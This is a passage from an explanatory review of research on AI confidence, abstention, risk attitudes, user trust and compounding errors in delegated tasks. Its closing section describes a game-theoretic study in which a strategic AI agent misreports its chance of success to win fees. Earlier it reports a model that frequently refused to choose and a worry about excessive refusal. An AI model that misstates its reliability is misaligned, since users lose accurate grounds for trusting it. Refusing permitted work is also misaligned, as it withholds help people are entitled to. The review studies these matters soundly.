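An agent that processes loan applications can pass a difficult case to a person instead of abstaining. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the cost of that person's time with the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs R times as much as a referral, the agent should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 1/R. This is the usual threshold with λ = R − 1, because, compared with referring the case, acting correctly saves the cost of one referral and a mistake adds the cost of R − 1 referrals.

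In the study, eight models made yes-or-no predictions about real decisions on record, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether readers would call a comment toxic. The prompt usually supplied a statistical hint with a known accuracy, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

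All the models escalated less when the hint was more accurate, but their overall levels differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to estimate the hint accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was over 100%, so by the fitted line it would escalate most cases even with a perfect hint. The prompt included no costs here, so none of these levels is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions would also unintentionally get an agent that escalates far fewer cases.

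To estimate how accurate the models believed themselves to be, the researchers removed the hint about accuracy, measured how often the models escalated, and found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates in single conditions ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Someone who used it for both tasks would get needless escalations on loans and too few on toxic comments.

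DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then set the cost ratio at 4, which puts the threshold at 75%, and counted how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the cost had almost no effect unless the model could also reason at length. The results with extra reasoning come from only 50 scenarios per condition, but the gains of 17 and 22 points are large. They are also consistent with the results of the box game, in which models chose well when they had the odds and worked through the arithmetic. GPT-5-mini's response to the cost ratio is further evidence that its abstention rate can change, even though it stayed steady in RiskEval.

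DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model then made nearly every decision correctly, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the same calculation. At a cost ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were then right. The model had learned the calculation but had not become better at estimating its own chance of being right, and no hint is available for a question like the tenant's.

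### Attitudes to risk

A model with accurate odds and correct arithmetic may still prefer the safer option. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of $5 or $15, for an average of $10. Someone who would accept as little as $8.50 for certain instead is giving up an average of $1.50 to avoid the risk. Economists call this risk aversion, and the $8.50 the certainty equivalent. A risk-averse model would answer only at some probability of being correct above λ/(1+λ), while a risk-seeking model would answer at a lower one.

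Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts a model values as much as a gamble, for models as recent as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the gambles had even odds. In one, the model chose between a sure amount of play money and a 50% chance of 20 units, worth 10 on average. The certainty equivalent was 7.6 for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts rose in steps of one, so 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

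GPT-5.6 also gave almost the same answers when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. The researchers suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly just calculate the expected value. Older models came closer to being risk-neutral when the prompt let them reason first, which supports this explanation.

Larger sums made the newer models more cautious. GPT-5.6 was neutral about a gamble worth $10 but would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid one worth $10 million. The figure rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A trial with small sums would therefore understate how cautious these models are with large ones. People also tend to become more cautious as the stakes grow, so the models may have learned this from human writing, but it may also have come from post-training, and Mikaelson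 and colleagues can't tell which.

Some models also chose differently depending on whose money was at stake. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the 20-unit gamble was 9.1 when it played for itself and 8.0 when it played for a person. GPT-5.6 treated the two cases alike. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to choose very often, and Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are moving towards either strict neutrality or excessive refusal.

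These gambles differ greatly from the tenant's problem. The model is told the odds, which are even, whereas the dangerous cases usually combine a high chance of being right with a small chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does in practice. GPT-5.6's near-perfect neutrality shows that it can apply the rule to odds it reads in a prompt, as GPT-4o mostly could with the boxes. But the experiments that penalised wrong answers to real questions all used models from before mid-2026, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 would also abstain correctly when it has to estimate the odds itself. The method of measurement also matters. Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* that earlier studies of models' risk preferences gave mixed results, and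 that fixed lists of choices can measure a preference only as precisely as the gaps between the choices allow.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind, sort patients by urgency and invest money, all under uncertain danger. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then made a decision, so the researchers could compare how boldly they acted at the same level of perceived danger. This distinguishes a model that misjudges a risk from one that judges it correctly and takes it anyway, and better calibration would help only the former.

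Five of the six models kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. An operator who tested it only on triage would have wrongly expected it to be cautious with a drone. The models also differed much less from one another than the people did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, but they tested no models that hadn't been through it, and they acknowledge elsewhere that behaviour alone can't show whether differences between models come from RLHF, the training data or the architecture.

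More direct evidence comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), who report that tuning models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse, and that prompting doesn't remove the added caution. Across 50 models, they found that a 10% higher ethics score went with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. Jing Du, who co-wrote the drone study, makes a similar claim in an interview quoted by gHale (2026) in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*. He says his team saw "significant differences before and after" training on human feedback, but gives no figures.

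Post-training makes models more careful with money, but they still answer questions they will probably get wrong. This is probably because a prompt about investments or lotteries is framed as a choice between risks, and a factual question usually isn't. Most of the models in the answer-or-refuse experiments treated a science question as a problem to solve, even when the prompt stated a penalty. Showing that a model is cautious with a portfolio therefore tells a developer little about whether it will tell the tenant to ring the clerk instead of guessing.

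## How people interpret confident answers from a model

When an assistant gives a tenant an appeal deadline instead of sending him to the court clerk, he has to decide how far to trust it. He hoped to avoid checking the statute, so he judges the answer by how sure it sounds, how much it explains and how well it reads. These cues are useful when a person wrote the answer, because someone who doesn't know the appeal rules usually can't write three orderly paragraphs about them. They are less reliable with a language model, which can write such paragraphs even when its deadline is wrong.

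### Wording and length

The first few words of an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou and colleagues recorded how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 84% for both "It's most likely" and "I am sure it's", although "most likely" openly allows for error. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

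*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge real model answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants didn't see.

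The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUROC for the readers' estimates was only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the readers' estimates had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how reliable the answers were. Readers who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than the others at judging the answers.

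Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them evenly over the models' range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in answers that sounded more certain, although the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's own confidence. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers of about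 nine words).

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This selection simulates an assistant whose wording reflects its confidence, but no participant used such an assistant, so the result leaves out anything users might learn from experience with one.

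Matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Honest wording helps most when people can check an answer elsewhere, as the tenant can by calling the clerk.

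It is less clear why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models learn to give detailed explanations through RLHF because raters prefer them, which would fit with annotators' bias against hedging. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Their experiments don't test either hypothesis.

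### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

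Participants in the first four experiments could ask for the model's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
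| 1a | No | 36% / 6% | Not given |
| 1b | No | 44% / 3% | Not given |
| 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) and other press coverage reported that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. These figures come from different sets of participants. The "I don't know" figures are from Study 1b, which had the largest fall. The accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups in the later studies, and only Study 2 measured confidence. However, "I don't know" responses fell steeply in every study, so combining the figures doesn't misrepresent the direction of the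 change.

Participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out.

Payment helped a little. In Study 3, where each question came with a reminder of the stakes, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Paid participants were also more often right and more often said "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people said "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

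The payment rule sets the error penalty λ at 1, so an answer is worth giving if it has at least a 50% chance of being right. In Study 3, paid participants without AI were right on about 46% of the questions they attempted and lost an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI were right on about 17% and lost an average of 6 cents. Both groups would have done better by always saying "I don't know".

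In Study 2, paid participants with AI gave an average confidence rating of 73.5 and were right 17% of the time, while those without AI gave an average rating of 37.7 and were right 33% of the time. If the participants with AI meant their rating as a probability, answering was the correct decision at a threshold of 50%, and their mistake was believing the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open. An available answer might also make committing to it feel easier, or its fluency might suppress the doubt that would normally make someone pause.

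The design can't show the net effect of ordinary AI advice, which is often right. Someone who gets a quarter of these questions right alone would do much better by copying an assistant that got 90% right, and would have good reason to stop saying "I don't know". GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Participants who had good past experiences with assistants had some reason to expect good advice, and couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Sensible delegation therefore remains a possible explanation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules it out.

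### Hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested whether people are more careful when a model's answers express doubt. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw AI answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group had no AI. All participants could look things up.

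| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points, while impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Participants more often attributed first-person hedges to the system's own limits, and impersonal ones to a hard question or conflicting sources. This may be why first-person hedges made them warier. Even so, when the AI was wrong, participants who saw first-person hedges did much worse than those without any AI. Nearly all participants without AI searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those who saw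 unhedged answers.

If the rates in the last two columns stayed the same, people given unhedged answers would do better than people without AI once the assistant was right more than about 75% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 83% of questions right, compared with 77% without it. These estimates are rough. The rates come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, and they probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, because people may trust a better assistant more.

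The hedges themselves contained no information, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random. A hedge changes the odds that an answer is right according to

odds after seeing the hedge = odds before × P(hedge if right) / P(hedge if wrong)

In the experiment, the AI hedged half the time whether it was right or wrong, so a hedge didn't change the odds that its answer was correct. Nor does adding "please consult a professional" to every answer. The random hedges still made users more accurate overall because the AI was wrong so often. Among users who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge raised accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedges would make users less accurate if the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time.

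Hedging can also make people less willing to use a system. Participants who saw first-person hedges scored 2.91 for willingness on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One called the system "very non-committal in its answers" and so "didn't feel [they] could trust it".

### Rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting advice that would have helped. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente et al., 2026) measured both in 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about a quarter.

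The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong answers low confidence, but by only two points when the labels were reversed. The puzzles differed between these conditions and always came in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles.

The two mistakes weren't equally common. Participants who had solved a puzzle themselves usually kept their answer when the AI gave wrong advice, even with high confidence, though high confidence made them switch more often. But participants who had started with a wrong answer, and then saw the right one labelled with low confidence, kept their own far more often than they switched. An assistant that understates its confidence can therefore also do its users considerable harm, because the legal student and people who can't afford a lawyer and have no better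 source lose useful answers.

Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label fitted the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer training on such ratings would have more reason to make the model sound sure than to make its confidence accurate.

### Accuracy figures and records on similar cases

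A developer could also tell users how often the system is right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. The AI helper was a conventional statistical model, not a language model, and was right 80% of the time. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
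|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with overall accuracy of 80% stated at the start | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more, but their decisions were not significantly better than those of people without AI. Users can't work out which predictions to doubt from an average, but they can from the AI's accuracy on similar people or its confidence in each prediction. Both groups with this information did significantly better than the group without AI, but the gain was one or two decisions in 40, and the researchers recruited the group without AI separately.

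*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) retells the study for doctors. It recommends showing a system's record on similar cases and describes this as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The original results don't support this well. Behzad and colleagues deliberately included errors where both the AI's confidence and its record on similar people were misleadingly high. In those cases, the odds that participants followed the wrong prediction were 1.9 times as high with the record, and 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, as with the prediction alone. The difference between the record and the confidence score was not statistically significant. The record did help with errors where it was low, cutting the odds of following the AI by 45%.

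For the tenant, a record on similar cases might be the assistant's accuracy on appeal deadlines in his state. He could learn much more from that than from its accuracy on legal questions in general, but someone would first have to check enough of its answers about those deadlines.

### Whether experience corrects trust

Under the right conditions, users learn from experience which answers to trust. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right, and got immediate feedback. Their predictions became more accurate and better calibrated over the trials, even when the AI's confidence was systematically off, so in effect they learned to correct for the error.

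*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with a model. They adjusted how much they relied on it only when they learned the right answers. Otherwise, a model that was always wrong stayed as persuasive as one that was always right. By the last trials without feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had started out unsure and 44% of the time when they had started out confident.

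Feedback didn't always protect people either. Their reliance on the unhelpful model fell to about the level of chance only when they had been very confident in their own answers and had learned that the model kept getting things wrong. Trust showed little sign of growing over the trials, mainly because it started high. In one experiment, people followed the model 83% of the time on the first trial.

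Both sets of experiments compress experience into a series of trials. Fewer studies examine more natural use, and most of those rely on people's reports of how much they trust the system, which may not match their behavior. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a user survey, found that some people who said they checked everything also accepted summaries uncritically. It recommends studies that follow people over time.

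*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed the same students twice about how their trust in the coding assistant Copilot had changed, first after a short period of use and again after a project. Some had used Copilot before. Among those whose trust rose at first, 49% reported a further rise after the project and 40% reported a fall. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works, so longer use gives them some basis for changing their minds. But the survey can't show whether the changes made their trust more accurate.

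Writing offers less feedback of this kind. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model's help for one session. Trust stayed stable for about three-quarters of them, rose steadily for 16% and fell steadily for 1%. On average, trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while people's belief in their own ability fell by about the same amount.

Experience therefore corrects users' trust mainly when they soon find out whether an answer was right. The law student gets feedback whenever her class goes over an answer, but the tenant may ask about an eviction deadline only once, and if he relies on a wrong answer, he will probably find out when the court rejects his appeal. The correction also may not last when a developer replaces the model. GPT-4o and o3, for instance, stated similar confidence on Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles but differed widely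 in accuracy.

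## What happens when decisions are delegated repeatedly

A tenant may ask about his appeal deadline only once, but a legal-aid office that puts every such question to the same assistant relies on it thousands of times. If the decisions are separate and the stakes are fixed, the results add up. A decision that earns 0.70 on average earns about 70 over 100 repetitions, and one that loses 2.15 on average loses about 215. Repetition doesn't turn an average gain into a loss. Overconfidence does more damage when one decision affects the next, or when many decisions share the same mistake.

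### Chains of steps

Suppose an agent prepares the tenant's appeal in 20 steps, such as finding the statute, working out the date and filling in the form. A mistake at any step spoils the filing. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chain succeeds with probability q^20. The table also gives the chain's average payoff at an error penalty of λ = 1.

| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Average payoff |
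|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | +0.96 |
| 99% | 82% | +0.64 |
| 95% | 36% | −0.28 |
| 90% | 12% | −0.76 |

At this penalty, a single step is worth delegating if the agent is more than 50% reliable, so it hardly matters whether an agent that states 99% confidence is right 95% of the time. Over 20 steps, that gap grows from four percentage points to 46. The user expects the appeal to succeed 82% of the time, but it succeeds 36% of the time, which is below the 50% threshold, so delegating it was the wrong decision.

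For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to be about 99.7% reliable. Establishing this takes a lot of testing, because even in 300 trial steps, an agent at 99.7% would make about one mistake and an agent at 99% about three.

These figures are calculated on the assumption that nobody repairs a mistake. If a check at each step corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, which raises the chain's chance of success from 36% to 82%.

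*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Each edit was paired with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original document, so the study scored the damage by comparing the returned document with the original. The last column of the next table shows what the score would have been after 20 edits if every pair of edits had done as much proportional damage as the first.

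| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Calculated from the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |

The damage was large, though it built up more slowly than simple multiplication predicts, perhaps because an edit can't destroy the same passage twice. A short test would have been misleading, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. The score measures how much of a document survives, not the chance that everything in it is right. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so someone who spot-checks a few lines could easily miss them.

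### Bets that compound

In a chain of delegated decisions, an overconfident agent attempts work that it should have left alone. Confidence can also determine how much to risk, as when an investor puts more money behind a forecast that looks more certain.

Take a bet at even odds, where a winning stake doubles and a losing one disappears. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. If p is the chance of winning, the average change in the logarithm of wealth is

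G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Logarithms are convenient here because repeated bets multiply wealth and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. To find the best stake, set the derivative to zero:

p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs described in 1956, gives the share of current wealth to stake on each repeated bet for the fastest long-run growth. Suppose a bet pays even odds and the true chance of winning is 0.6, but a model's estimate is 0.8. The correct stake is 20% of current wealth, but a bettor who uses the model's estimate would stake 60%.

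| Probability used | Stake | G per bet | $1,000 after 60 wins and 40 losses | Chance of being ahead after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | 20% | +0.020 | $7,490 | 82% |
| 0.8 (stated) | 60% | −0.085 | $0.21 | 9% |

Every one of these bets is favourable. Someone who places a single $10 bet gains $2 on average whether they think the chance of winning is 0.6 or 0.8, because they would take the bet at any chance above 0.5. The overconfident bettor's average wealth grows by 12% per bet. After 100 bets, however, that average comes from a few very lucky runs, and in the typical run almost nothing is left. This happens because a loss takes away 60% of the bettor's wealth, and a win on the next bet adds only 60% of what remains.

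Wealth would still have grown in the long run if the model had been only moderately overconfident, stating anything up to about 0.69. Stating either 0.55 or 0.65 cuts the growth rate from 0.020 to 0.015. The direction of the error matters much more when the error is large. If the model rates a favourable bet as a coin flip, the bettor stakes nothing, but if it overstates the chance of winning enough, he is ruined. Experienced gamblers therefore often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Halving the stake here, from 60% to 30%, raises the growth rate from −0.085 to 0.015 without any improvement in the model's calibration.

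Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the general result for a bettor who spreads money across the outcomes in proportion to his beliefs:

growth = D(truth, market odds) − D(truth, beliefs)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RLHF also uses in its drift penalty. The bettor's gain per bet is the market's error minus his own. In the example, someone who knew the true probability would gain 0.020 per bet against the market's 0.5, but believing 0.8 reduces that by 0.105, to −0.085.

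Grady and colleagues also tested how models bet in practice. They gave AI agents a bankroll, decades of football data and the bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season, and asked them to maximise long-run growth. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Only three of 25 runs made a profit, and several models went broke in some runs.

Miscalibration is probably only part of the explanation. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, and a model's forecasts have to be a good deal more accurate than the market's to overcome that. But the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that recognised it had no advantage could have kept nearly all its money.

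### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its errors occur at random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four questions, and the same five models had an average pass rate of 86%.

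GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have had a 70% chance of getting all 16 answers in a group right, but it did so in 92.4% of groups. Its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Giving it four tries at a question raised the chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so asking again would hardly ever have exposed a mistake. Weaker models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

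These rates don't carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges in correct answers, so it's unclear how useful the warnings were.

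A persistent error matters more when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 tenants in one state ask an assistant for their appeal deadline, and there is a 10% chance that it has learned the rule wrongly. Because every answer depends on the same learned rule, there is a 90% chance that it misleads none of them and a 10% chance that it misleads them all. If its errors were independent, it would still mislead 100 tenants on average, but the number would nearly always be between 80 and 120, and a legal-aid office could plan for that.

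In general, if each of n answers is wrong with probability p and any two errors have correlation φ, the variance of the share of wrong answers is

p(1 − p) × (φ + (1 − φ)/n)

Adding tenants shrinks only the second term. The standard deviation for 1,000 tenants is about one percentage point when φ = 0, but when φ = 1 it is 30 points for any number of tenants.

The same arithmetic limits how much one can gain by polling several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts k correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

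effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Identical copies of a model make the same errors (φ = 1), so together they count as only one vote. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

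Human readers also disagree about some of Kohli's sentence pairs, but the same pattern appears on questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote often missed the right answer because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

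*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

In a simulation, up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. If the firms shared one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Not all of this exclusion is error, since competent recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants. But if the shared model wrongly ranked a strong applicant below the top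 quarter, no firm would interview them.

Shared errors also weaken the checks that might rescue a chain of steps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to an agent that errs with probability a and a checker that would err with probability b:

P(both wrong) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

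Here ρ is the correlation between the agent's errors and the checker's. Suppose the agent is wrong at 5% of steps, the checker is wrong at 10%, and the agent corrects every error the checker catches. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at 0.5% of steps, and a 20-step chain succeeds 90% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, both are wrong at 2.5% of steps, and the chain succeeds 61% of the time. If the checker repeats all of the agent's mistakes, the chain succeeds 36% of the time.

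Choosing a checker from a different model family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to detect whether each model judged a claim true or false. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as their family, so an accurate checker may be a better choice than one that is merely from a different family.

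### An agent that gains by being hired

The errors discussed so far were unintentional. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when an agent knows its chance of success but earns money only if the user delegates.

The game has two players, a user and an AI agent. For each task, the user can do the work herself at a cost in effort of e, which always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee, c, and risk failure. Success is worth r. Doing the work herself earns r − e, and delegating to an agent with a chance ρ of success earns rρ − c on average. Delegating is therefore better when

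ρ > ρ* = 1 − (e − c)/r

With r = 1, c = 0.10 and e = 0.50, a success leaves her 0.40 better off than doing the work herself, and a failure leaves her 0.60 worse off. The ratio of loss to gain is λ = 1.5, so the familiar decision threshold λ/(1+λ) gives ρ* = 0.60.

The user can't see ρ, which in the experiment was 0.85 for an easy task and 0.15 for a hard one. The agent reported one of these two figures to her. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic agent reports whichever one earns it more in fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is capable enough to find most tasks easy. She learns how a task turned out only if she delegates it.

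Honesty is not an equilibrium. Suppose that every agent reports truthfully and the user knows it. She delegates when an agent reports 0.85 and does the work herself when it reports 0.15. An agent with a hard task earns nothing by telling the truth and 0.10 by claiming 0.85. It will probably fail, but honest agents also fail at 15% of easy tasks, so a user who believes that all agents are honest attributes the failure to bad luck. Because the lie carries no penalty, strategic agents will tell it, and her belief that everyone is honest can't last.

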